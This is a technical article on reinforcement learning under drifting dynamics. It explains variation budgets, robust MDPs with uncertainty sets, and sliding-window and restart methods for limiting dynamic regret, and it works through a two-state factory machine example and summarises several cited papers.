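# Robust Markov decision processes with drifting dynamics and variation budgets

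## What is a drifting Markov decision process, and what does a variation budget measure?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes the state of a system and picks an action. The system then yields a reward and moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives.

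In a textbook MDP the transition probabilities are fixed, but in practice they can drift as parts wear, demand shifts and operating conditions vary, so a policy that was optimal last year may not be now. No guarantee is possible if the probabilities can change without limit, so most results for drifting MDPs assume a variation budget, a number that caps the total change over the whole period of operation. Robust planners use such limits to prepare for the worst permitted drift. In online learning, the agent starts without knowing the MDP and has to learn it while it changes.

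### A machine with two states

Consider a factory machine that is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it at full speed or gently. When it is broken, the only action is to attempt a repair.

| State and action | Reward | Probability of working next | Probability of being broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, full speed | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Working, gentle | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
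| Broken, repair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two probability columns form the transition kernel. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state, so this machine has two, "always full speed" and "always gentle". In a time-dependent policy, the action can also depend on the time.

Which policy is best depends on how the operator adds up rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes episodic tasks, which end and start afresh, from continual ones, which may run forever. The natural objective is the expected total reward per episode in an episodic task of fixed length, and the long-run average reward per step in a continual task. A discounted objective multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. This amounts to assuming that the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, so γ =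 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

Under the average-reward objective, full speed is the better policy at first. The machine works 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6 of the time at full speed and earns 0.833 per step. Run gently, it works 96% of the time but earns only 0.769. If the failure probability at full speed rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the average reward at full speed drops to 0.714, and gentle running becomes the better policy. The two policies tie when that probability is exactly 0.15.

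To describe such a change, let the kernel and the rewards carry a time index, p_t(s′|s,a) and r_t(s,a). At each step t they define an ordinary MDP, M_t, and a drifting MDP is the sequence M_1, …, M_T. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, also require the changes to happen independently of the policy. A decline in the quality of the raw material meets this condition, but wear caused by running at full speed does not, so a modeller would have to include the degree of wear in the state.

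### Variation as path length

The variation budget reached MDPs from the study of bandits, which are MDPs with a single state: the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, took the largest change in any arm's mean reward from one step to the next, added these changes up over time, and required the sum to stay below a given number. Cheung and colleagues, and in parallel Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the definition to MDPs with separate sums for rewards and transitions:

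B_r = Σ_t max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s,a) − r_t(s,a)|

B_p = Σ_t max_{s,a} ‖p_{t+1}(·|s,a) − p_t(·|s,a)‖₁

Both sums run from t = 1 to T − 1, where T is the number of steps. The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the L1 norm, which adds the absolute differences over all possible next states. Two distributions that share no possible next state differ by 2 in this norm. These formulas give the variation that occurs, and a budget is any number at least that large. Cheung and colleagues use the same symbols for the variation and the budget. The total budget is B = B_r + B_p.

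In the machine example, a rise in the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.20 changes the row (0.90, 0.10) into (0.80, 0.20), an L1 distance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The rise adds 0.2 to B_p whether it happens in one step or in 100 equal steps of 0.002 each. If the probability instead jumps back and forth between the two values 50 times, B_p is 50 × 0.2 = 10, even though the probability ends at its starting value.

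| Path of the failure probability | Final value | B_p | Largest single-step change | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump from 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 equal steps from 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| 50 jumps between 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |

Variation is therefore the length of the path that the MDP travels, not its distance from the starting point, and the initial values do not count toward it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) also defines the budget as a bound on only the consecutive changes.

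The changes can happen at any time. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns that both use a budget of 3, one spread over the whole horizon and the other finished in the first third. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives as the main advantage of the definition that it covers both slow and abrupt change.

Because the variation budget measures path length, small fluctuations add up to a large budget if they persist. Suppose the failure probability moves up or down by 0.001 at random at every step and stays between 0.10 and 0.20. The kernel is never more than 0.2 from where it started, yet after a million steps B_p is about 2,000. Besbes and colleagues proved that if the budget grows in proportion to T, the losses of any algorithm must too, so a budget is useful only if it grows more slowly than T. Their result covers rewards that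 follow a Brownian motion, the continuous version of such a random walk.

Because the formulas take a maximum over states and actions, only the largest change at each step enters the sum. Suppose the chance of a successful repair also falls, from 0.5 to 0.4, which is another L1 change of 0.2. B_p rises by 0.2 if both changes happen at the same step, and by 0.4 if they happen a day apart. A change at a state and action that the agent never tries counts as much as any other change of the same size. Cheung and colleagues note that a different norm would change only how their bounds depend on the numbers of states and actions.

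### Drift rates, change counts and episodes

A drift rate ρ limits the change in each step instead of the total. A rate implies a budget, since B can be at most ρ(T − 1), but a budget does not imply a useful rate. With B_p = 0.2, for example, the full jump from 0.10 to 0.20 may come at any step. An operator who measured the kernel k steps ago and relies on a drift rate knows that the kernel has moved by at most kρ since then. An operator who relies only on the budget must allow for all of the remaining budget from the next step onward. This difference affects how large the uncertainty set, the set of kernels a robust planner treats as possible, has to be.

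Other work counts the changes in a piecewise stationary MDP, which stays constant except at a finite number L of abrupt changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, L changes use at most L of reward budget and 2L of transition budget, so a small count implies a small budget. A small budget doesn't imply a small count, since the gradual path in the table has 100 changes and a variation of only 0.2. Ortner and colleagues argue for measuring variation because guarantees based on it can remain useful when the MDP changes a little at every step, while guarantees based on L do not.

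The definition is different for episodic problems, so budgets from different papers are not comparable. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares step h of one episode with step h of the next and sums the differences over all steps and episodes. It does not limit change within an episode. If each week is an episode, and the failure probability climbs from 0.10 on Monday to 0.20 on Friday in the same way every week, the variation is zero. A permanent rise of the same size adds 0.2 for every step of the episode, or 20 for an episode of 100 steps.

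*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) deals with restless bandits, whose arms keep changing state whether or not the agent selects them. Its formula has one term per episode, and T counts episodes, so the permanent rise would add 0.2 once. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also adds one term per episode, but each term measures the distance between continuous functions that describe a physical system. Interpreting a figure such as "B = 20" requires knowing which of these sums produced it.

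### Dynamic regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses relative to some benchmark. The classical benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight, which can be too low a standard when the MDP drifts. Suppose the machine runs for 10,000 steps and its failure probability is 0.10 in the first half and 0.20 in the second, a variation of just 0.2. Always running at full speed earns about 0.774 per step, always running gently earns 0.769, and switching at the halfway point earns 0.801. An agent with no regret against the best fixed policy therefore still earns about 275 units less than one that switches, and this loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

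Besbes and colleagues made the same point for bandits, where the gap between the best fixed choice and the best sequence of choices can grow linearly in T. Iten and colleagues call regret against one fixed policy "inappropriate" when the optimal policy may change. The alternative is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a decision maker who always knows the current MDP and acts optimally for it. This standard is much harder, and no learner can meet it under unlimited drift, because what it has learned may no longer be useful. The budget limits drift so that past data can still inform present decisions, and algorithms discard data once it is too old to trust.

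### The diameter

Average-reward analyses need one more quantity. The diameter D of an MDP is the expected time needed to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that trip, taken for the worst pair of states:

D = max_{s≠s′} min_π E[steps from s to s′ under π]

With a failure probability of 0.10, the machine takes an average of 2 steps to go from broken to working and 10 to go from working to broken, even at full speed, so the diameter D is 10. With a failure probability of 0.20, the diameter is 5. Cheung and colleagues assume that every M_t in a drifting MDP has a finite diameter and write D_max for the largest, which is 10 here.

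The worst trip is a breakdown, which no operator wants, but it matters because a learner can estimate the chance of a successful repair only when the machine is broken. If breakdowns came once in 1,000 steps, the learner would wait about that long for each chance to observe a repair. In an episodic task, restarts limit such waits, and discounting makes distant consequences count for less. The average-reward setting has neither, so the analysis must account directly for the time it takes to move between states.

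The diameter D also limits how much a change in the kernel can matter. Starting with a working machine instead of a broken one adds a fixed amount of reward in the long run, which is 1.67 units when the failure probability is 0.10. The largest such difference between two states is the bias span, and it never exceeds the diameter. Ortner and colleagues use this to show that if the rewards change by at most Δ_r and the transitions by at most Δ_p, the optimal average reward changes by at most Δ_r + D·Δ_p. For the rise from 0.10 to 0.20, this bound is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is useless because the average can never exceed 1. Replacing D with the bias span gives 0.33, and the true change is 0.064. Ortner and colleagues note that the bound is still the best possible in general, because some MDPs attain it.

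A better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the diameter altogether. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a lower bound that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 for MDPs that do not drift. With S states, A actions and diameter D, regret over T steps must be at least of order √(DSAT) in the worst case.

An infinite diameter causes a different problem. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares two nearly identical MDPs. In one, a transition with tiny probability ε allows an average reward of 1, and the diameter is 1/ε. In the other, ε is zero, the diameter is infinite, and the best average reward is 1/2. A learner that has not yet seen the rare transition cannot tell which MDP it faces, and any algorithm that keeps looking for the transition loses reward while searching.

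### Two comparators and the gap between them

"Acts optimally for the current MDP" is ambiguous, and the two 2019 papers use different comparators. Ortner and colleagues use the best T-step policy, whose expected total reward J_T is the largest that any time-dependent policy can collect from the given starting state. Such a policy can plan around future changes, for example by protecting the machine just before repairs become slow. Cheung and colleagues instead use the optimal long-run average reward g_t of each M_t, computed as if M_t would last forever. Their dynamic regret is Σ_t g_t minus the learner's expected total reward.

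The comparators are equal in a bandit because no state carries over from one step to the next, but they differ in an MDP even without drift. For example, at a constant failure probability of 0.10, the sum of averages is 0.833 T. Over a long run the best policy collects about 0.28 more than that if the machine starts out working, and about 1.39 less if it starts out broken. The sum is convenient because it splits into separate intervals, whereas in J_T each action affects the states, and so the rewards, of later steps.

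Cheung and colleagues justify their choice with an inequality. If T ≥ B_r + 2D_max·B_p > 0, then

Σ_t g_t ≥ J_T − 4(D_max + 1)·√((B_r + 2D_max·B_p)·T).

The proof divides the horizon into blocks of W steps and compares every step in a block with the block's first MDP. Each block adds an error of at most 2D_max, because a policy may start the block in a favourable state, plus an error from drift within the block, which grows with W. The errors over the whole horizon total at most 4T·D_max/W + 2W·(B_r + 2D_max·B_p). A larger W reduces the first term but increases the second, and a W close to √(T/(B_r + 2D_max·B_p)) balances them.

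The inequality shows only that the sum of averages is not far below what the best policy can earn. A learner with low regret against the sum therefore also has low regret against the best T-step policy, up to the error term. But the sum may be more than any policy can earn. For example, if the reward moved to a different state at every step, and travelling there took several steps, each g_t would be high but no policy could collect the reward.

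As printed, the inequality also fails for budgets very close to zero. The machine that starts out working earns about 0.28 more than the sum of averages. A tiny drift barely changes that surplus but makes the error term almost zero. The inequality fails because the block length would have to exceed the whole horizon once B_r + 2D_max·B_p drops below 1/T. Treating the horizon as a single block repairs the argument, and the error is then at most 2D_max + 2.

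At ordinary horizons the error term is very loose. For the machine whose failure probability jumps once, halfway through 10,000 steps, it equals 44 × √(4 × 10,000) = 8,800, although the total reward cannot exceed 10,000 and the true difference between the comparators is less than 2. Ortner and colleagues put the difference at order L·D for an MDP with L abrupt changes, which is order 10 for this machine. When changes are few and abrupt, counting them gives a much better estimate of the difference than the variation budget does.

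## How do robust Markov decision processes handle dynamics that change over time?

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the single transition kernel of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set of possible kernels. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The literature describes the worst case as the work of an imaginary adversary who picks kernels to minimize the planner's return.

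Robust Markov decision processes were developed to handle estimation error, not drift. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, and that estimates of these probabilities are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, builds uncertainty sets from the confidence regions around such estimates. The same method covers drift if the set contains every kernel the system will pass through, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true kernel leaves the set.

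### The robust Bellman equation

Planners solve an ordinary MDP with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum over the uncertainty set:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} [ r(s,a) + γ·Σ_{s′} p(s′)·V(s′) ]

U(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. To solve the equation, the planner starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the only solution. Over a finite horizon, the planner works backwards from the last step, and U(s,a) can differ at each step. Iyengar proved that the best policy need not be random or depend on the past, and that for sets based on confidence regions the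 computation takes only modestly longer than ordinary planning.

Suppose that, for the machine from the previous section with γ = 0.99, only the failure probability at full speed is uncertain, between 0.10 and 0.20. The adversary always picks 0.20 because a broken machine is worth less than a working one.

| Policy | Value of a working machine at 0.10 | Value at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always full speed | 83.6 | 71.8 |
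| Always gentle | 77.0 | 77.0 |

The robust planner runs the machine gently, which guarantees a return of 77.0. If the failure probability never rises, this caution reduces the return by 6.6 units, or about 8%.

The equation takes a separate minimum at each state and action. That is correct only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. Iyengar describes rectangularity as "a sort of independence assumption" and warns that it is not always appropriate. For instance, wear in a single bearing might affect both failures and repairs.

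The rectangularity assumption can be relaxed only a little. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that among closed, bounded and convex sets, only rectangular ones give correct answers for every choice of rewards. Their definition of rectangular includes sets that link the actions within one state but do not link different states, although the best policy may then have to randomise. Some sets in which a few shared factors drive many rows of the kernel also work, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state. But those sets give the same values as a larger rectangular set, so the guarantee is no less cautious.

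Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain that a planner who uses the robust Bellman equation anyway gets the value for the smallest rectangular set that contains the true uncertainty set, so the policy is overcautious. They also give a randomised algorithm that finds the true worst case, but it is slow.

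### One kernel forever, or a new choice at every step

A fixed adversary chooses one kernel before the first step and keeps it, while a time-varying adversary chooses again from the same set at every step and can take into account what has happened so far. The time-varying adversary could also choose the same kernel every time, so the planner can never do better against it than against the fixed one. Li and Shapiro (2023) study a closely related contrast between "static" and "game" formulations, and how rectangularity connects them.

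If the set is rectangular, the two adversaries are equally harmful in a discounted problem with an infinite horizon. When the planner's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which its actions are the rows of the kernel. An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice each time it returns to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its choices over time. Rectangularity guarantees that the rows it picks in different states together form a kernel in the set. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that, for closed, bounded and convex sets, the values also agree when the planner optimizes over all policies, including those that depend on the past.

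The two adversaries can produce different worst-case values when the uncertainty set is non-rectangular. Suppose a machine has one of two kinds of spare part. At full speed, sturdy parts fail with probability 0.10 and simple parts with probability 0.20. A repair succeeds with probability 0.40 for sturdy parts and 0.80 for simple ones. Running the machine gently keeps the failure probability at 0.02 with either part.

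| Adversary | Worst average reward, full speed | Worst average reward, gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: one kind of part throughout | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Time-varying: simple parts while working, sturdy parts while broken | 0.667 | 0.762 |

The better policy is full speed against the fixed adversary but gentle running against the time-varying one. The time-varying adversary combines frequent failures with slow repairs, although neither kind of part has both. A robust Bellman equation that treated the two states separately would wrongly allow the same combination.

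The agreement can also fail over a finite horizon, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The most harmful kernel near the end may differ from the most harmful one at the beginning, but a fixed adversary must use the same kernel throughout.

These results imply that in a discounted problem with a rectangular set and no final step, no sequence of changes is worse for the planner than the worst constant kernel. A planner who has prepared for that kernel is therefore protected against any movement within the set. For the same reason, a limit on movement can't improve the guarantee if the initial kernel could be anywhere in the set. A drift bound helps a robust planner only if the planner also knows where the kernel is at some point in time.

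Even when the two assumptions give the same worst-case value, they can produce different policies when the goal of training is good average performance. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) trained investment policies in two simulators with an unknown average return, which stayed constant during each run in one and drifted in the other. The policy trained on constant returns gradually inferred the average and specialised to it. When the researchers then switched the average return from high to low, that policy adjusted slowly and ended with lower total utility than the policy trained on drift.

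### Why a total budget is harder

Suppose the planner knows the current kernel p and the remaining budget b. If the adversary changes the kernel by 0.2 at this step, it has 0.2 less budget for later steps. Its choices at different times are therefore linked, so the robust Bellman equation for a fixed uncertainty set no longer describes the problem.

The remedy is to include the kernel and the remaining budget in the state. Let d(p,p′) be the largest L1 change in any row, as in the definition of B_p. With fixed rewards and a finite horizon, the recursion becomes

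V_t(s,p,b) = max_a [ r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) · min_{p′: d(p,p′) ≤ b} V_{t+1}(s′, p′, b − d(p,p′)) ]

The agent acts under the kernel p, the system moves to s′, and the adversary then replaces p with p′, with the distance between the two kernels counted against its variation budget. The adversary therefore sees s′ before choosing p′. Cheung and colleagues require drift to be independent of the policy, so their drift cannot respond to the state in this way, and the recursion gives a lower bound on what the agent can achieve against it.

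The recursion is valid but rarely practical. A kernel with S states and A actions contains S·A·(S − 1) free numbers, or 360 for a small problem with 10 states and 4 actions. A grid with only ten values for each number would have 10^360 points, before counting the budget. The calculation is feasible only when very few of the probabilities can drift. In the machine example with one uncertain failure probability, the planner tracks only that probability, the budget and whether the machine is working.

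A cap on the number of deviations is easier to handle. Suppose the failure probability is 0.10 at all but five steps, and the adversary chooses those five. The planner has to add only one variable to the state, the number of deviations left, which ranges from zero to five. The state does not need to include the current kernel because each deviation starts from the same nominal kernel.

Grand-Clément and colleagues describe k-rectangularity, a general version of this idea by Mannor, Mebel and Xu. Under k-rectangularity, once some rows of the kernel are known, at most k situations are possible for the rest. The best policy may depend on the past, but the planner can compute it efficiently by adding a count of past outcomes to the state. The method applies to finite horizons and requires the planner to observe which transition probabilities occurred.

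A deviation cap and a variation budget limit different quantities. If the failure probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and stays there for 1,000 steps, that counts as 1,000 deviations but a variation of only 0.2. A cap suits brief faults that clear up by themselves, while a variation budget also suits lasting change.

### Turning drift into a fixed set

A simpler approach is to ignore how much of the budget has been used and consider only where the kernel could be. The kernel's distance from its initial value cannot exceed the length of its path, so every row stays within an L1 distance of min(2, B) of its initial value, where 2 is the largest possible L1 distance. The kernels that satisfy this bound form a rectangular set, so the robust Bellman equation applies again.

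The next table does this for the original machine, allowing drift in every row. An L1 distance of B allows each probability to change by B/2. The last column shows how long drift at a rate of ρ = 0.001 per step would take to produce a set of the same size.

| L1 distance allowed | Highest failure probability at full speed | Lowest repair probability | Guaranteed average reward at full speed | Steps at ρ = 0.001 |
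|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The guarantee reaches zero at a budget of 1, since a broken machine might then never work again. At a budget of 2 or more, the set includes every kernel, so the budget has no effect. Small persistent fluctuations like those in the previous section soon add up to more than 2, even if the kernel never moves far.

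In a discounted problem without a final step, the conversion to a fixed set loses nothing after the first step, even though the set allows the kernel to jump back and forth at every step, which would soon exceed the budget. The worst constant kernel in the set is as harmful as unlimited movement within it, and the adversary can reach that kernel with a single jump of size at most B.

The guarantee does not improve if the planner can see every change, either. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, in a convex rectangular set, the planner's worst-case value is the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first. The adversary can therefore switch immediately to a kernel under which even a fully informed planner earns no more than the robust value.

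Observation does help when the drift is milder than the worst case. Suppose again that only the failure probability at full speed can change, and that a budget of 0.2 allows one rise from 0.10 to 0.20. An operator who can see this probability runs at full speed until it rises, and gently afterwards. If the rise comes right after the first step, the operator collects 77.1, barely more than the 77.0 from running gently throughout. If the probability never rises, the operator collects 83.6.

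A large variation budget helps only a planner that keeps observing the system. If the budget B is 3 and the planner has already observed 2.9 of variation, the kernel must stay within 0.1 of its present position. Without measuring the changes, the planner can't rule out any kernel.

Under a drift rate, the set grows with every step since the last measurement, and at 0.001 per step it excludes nothing after 2,000 steps. This growth matters more when the planning horizon is long. With γ = 0.99, rewards 200 steps ahead are weighted at 13% and rewards 1,000 steps ahead at almost nothing, so the set is still small during the steps that matter most. With γ = 0.999, rewards 1,000 steps ahead keep 37% of their value, and the machine may be beyond repair by then.

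### Tree search with a widening set

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a planner that assumes the rewards and the transition probabilities each change by no more than a known amount per step. The planner is given the current MDP, which they call a snapshot, but not how that MDP will change. They measure changes in the transition probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, which weights the probability that moves by how far it moves. Moving probability to a neighbouring position therefore counts as a smaller change than moving the same amount across the map, whereas the L1 distance is the same in both cases.

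An exact worst case would require every snapshot to lie close to the one before it. The worst-case snapshots at different steps would then depend on one another, as they do under a total budget, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson judged this problem too hard to solve directly. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), constrains each future snapshot only relative to the current one, so a snapshot k steps ahead may differ from it by up to k times the permitted rate of change. This relaxation includes every permitted path, but it also allows paths that jump from one side of the set to the other in a single step, so its worst case can be more pessimistic than the exact one.

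RATS builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It takes the maximum where the agent chooses an action and the minimum where the adversary chooses a snapshot. After acting, the agent receives a new snapshot and starts again, so the set of possible snapshots shrinks back to one at every step. With S states and A actions, the number of leaves grows as (S·A)^depth. A full tree with 10 states, 4 actions and a depth of 6 has about 4 billion leaves.

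Lecarpentier and Rachelson derived a formula for the worst snapshot to avoid solving an optimisation problem at every adversary node. The formula moves the same fraction of every other next state's probability to the worst one. Their proof is wrong, and the formula does not always give the minimum expected value. Suppose that three next states have values 0, 0.1 and 1, that each is one unit from the other two, that the second and third each have probability 0.5, and that the drift bound is 0.5. The formula gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an expected value of 0.275. But the bound also allows moving all of the third state's probability to the first, which lowers the expected value to 0.05. RATS can therefore underestimate the danger, even though its relaxation makes it more cautious. Solving a linear program at each node would correct the error.

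Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with two bridges. An agent starts in the middle and can walk to a goal on the left or a nearer one on the right. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives -1. At first, every move goes in the intended direction. Over time, one or both bridges become slippery, and the probability of slipping sideways rises to 0.45. They compared RATS with a planner that treats the current dynamics as permanent and with one that is given the exact future dynamics.

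The snapshot planner always headed right at the start, and RATS always headed left, where the route is longer but safer. The snapshot planner earned a high return when only the left bridge became slippery and a low return when only the right one did. The return of RATS varied much less between these cases, and its average over the worst 5% of runs was the highest of the three planners. On that measure it beat even the planner with perfect foresight, because that planner maximised the average return and accepted some risk. The agents actually collected these returns, so the faulty formula does not invalidate them. But the environment was tiny, with episodes of at most 10 steps, and its drift patterns did not include every change that the rate allows.

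### Adversaries with limited speed

Drift in a physical system often comes from changes in a few parameters, such as mass or friction, that affect all of its transitions together. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) let the adversary control a vector ψ of these parameters instead of the whole kernel, and they limit how far ψ can move per step to a distance L. In their pendulum example, an ordinary robust planner would prepare for a rod whose length and mass change completely from one instant to the next, while a time-constrained planner prepares for gradual wear.

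The current parameter enters the state, and the adversary chooses a small change b:

V(s,ψ) = max_a min_{‖b‖ ≤ L} [ r(s,a) + γ·Σ_{s′} p_{ψ+b}(s′|s,a)·V(s′, ψ+b) ]

Zouitine and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges, even if the set is not rectangular. Unlike RATS, the method ties each step to the one before, and it remains manageable because ψ has only a few components. But the agent has to observe ψ. Otherwise, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the visible state.

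They therefore trained three kinds of agent: one that sees ψ, one that sees the previous state and action as a clue to ψ, and one that sees only the current state. The tests used five robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. The adversary could move the parameters by 0.001 per step, enough to take one parameter across its full range in 1,000 steps. The comparison included M2TD3, a robust learning algorithm with no limit on how fast its adversary can change the parameters, and domain randomisation, which trains an agent on randomly drawn parameters. The table shows scores averaged over the five robots and ten training runs, scaled so that ordinary training is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

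| Training method | Against a slow adversary | Worst constant parameters | Average over constant parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Unrestricted adversary (M2TD3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted adversary, ψ visible | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Slow adversary, current state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Slow adversary, previous state and action visible | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
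| Slow adversary, ψ visible | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Training against a slow adversary clearly improved performance when the test adversary was also slow. The agent that saw only the current state scored 2.90, nearly as high as the one that saw ψ, and it beat M2TD3 on all five robots. Seeing ψ does not explain the gain by itself, since M2TD3 with the same information scored only 1.39. The test adversary was a trained neural network, so it may have missed the worst case, although Zouitine and colleagues checked that its training had levelled off.

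The results for constant parameters are less clear. In theory, training against a slow adversary should still protect the agent from the worst parameters, because the adversary can start there and stay. The agent that saw only the current state matched M2TD3 on average, scoring 1.02 against 1.00, but the spread between training runs was 0.68 for that agent and 1.01 for M2TD3. On the four-legged Ant robot, the agent scored −0.06, no better than ordinary training. Limiting the adversary's speed made the policies less cautious, and on some robots they lost protection against lasting bad conditions.

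Zouitine and colleagues also bounded how fast the worst-case return of a policy can change when the agent does not see ψ. If the reward function is fixed, with values between 0 and 1, and each row of the kernel changes by at most L_P per step in the L1 norm, the return changes by at most γ·L_P/(1 − γ)² per step. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, this is 9.9 per step. The total return cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information after 11 steps. For the machine at full speed, raising the failure probability by 0.0005, which is an L1 change of 0.001, lowers the value by only about 0.07.

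### Rates instead of totals

Both methods limit the drift rate, and related models either do the same or fix the set of allowed dynamics. Lecarpentier and Rachelson cite two earlier examples. In 2002, Szita, Takács and Lőrincz bounded the "total variation distance" between successive kernels, which is half the L1 distance, so their bound limits the change at each step. In 2008, Csáji and Monostori studied MDPs that stay near a reference model. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extends robust planning to systems that evolve in continuous time, with an adversary that picks parameters from a fixed set. None of these methods computes a worst-case value under a cap on total variation over time.

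The time-constrained equation could be extended to enforce a budget on total change when only a few parameters drift. The planner would add the remaining budget to the state (s,ψ), subtract the size of each change from that budget, and forbid changes larger than what is left. The convergence proof would still apply, since it requires only a discount factor below 1 and valid transition probabilities. The state would grow by a single number, but the agent would have to know both the current parameters and how much they had already changed.

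## How does discarding old data limit regret under drift?

A robust planner starts from a known kernel, but an online learner has to estimate the kernel and the rewards from data that go out of date. A sliding window keeps only the latest W steps of data, and a restart schedule discards all data every W steps. In both cases, W has to be long enough for the estimates to be accurate but short enough for them to be current.

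### Balancing stale data against sampling error

A bandit with a few arms and rewards between 0 and 1 is the simplest example of the trade-off. Suppose the learner estimates each arm's mean reward from the last W steps. If a mean changes by d, the old observations stay in the window for at most W steps and bias the estimate by at most d at each step, so the change adds at most about dW to the regret. The changes sum to at most the variation budget B, so stale data adds at most about BW to the regret over the whole run, whether the drift is slow or abrupt.

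Sampling error works in the opposite direction. The average of W noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by about 1/√W, which costs about T/√W over T steps. Ignoring constants and the number of arms,

regret ≈ BW + T/√W.

The two terms are equal when W = (T/B)^(2/3), and each is then B^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The next table uses T = 1,000,000 and B = 10.

| Window W | Stale data, BW | Sampling error, T/√W | Sum |
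|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 44,700 | 49,700 |
| 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | More than T |

At the balanced window, the sum is about 4% of the largest possible total reward and within 6% of the formula's minimum, which is 40,700 at a window of 1,357. If B is below 1/√T, or 0.001 here, the balanced window is longer than the whole run, so the learner should keep all its data.

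In a bandit, it matters little how the algorithm discards old data. Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that periodic resets, sliding windows and discount factors (which give older observations less weight) all reach the best possible order of regret. Besbes and colleagues had already shown this for resets. Their policy, Rexp3, runs the standard bandit algorithm Exp3 and erases its memory after every batch of (K log K)^(1/3)·(T/B)^(2/3) steps, where K is the number of arms. With two arms and the numbers above, a batch has about 2,400 steps. Rexp3's regret is at most of order (K log K · B)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

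They also simulated Rexp3 on two arms with horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 steps. With a budget fixed at 3, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, regret grew as T^0.92, compared with a predicted T^0.83. These results don't contradict the theory, which limits the size of the regret but not how steeply it rises over a short range of horizons.

### Why no algorithm can do better

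Besbes and colleagues proved that every learner has regret of at least order (KB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) on some drifting bandit. Their proof divides the run into batches and randomly picks one good arm for each. That arm has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε during the batch, and all others have 1/2. Each pick is independent of the earlier ones, so nothing learned in one batch helps in the next.

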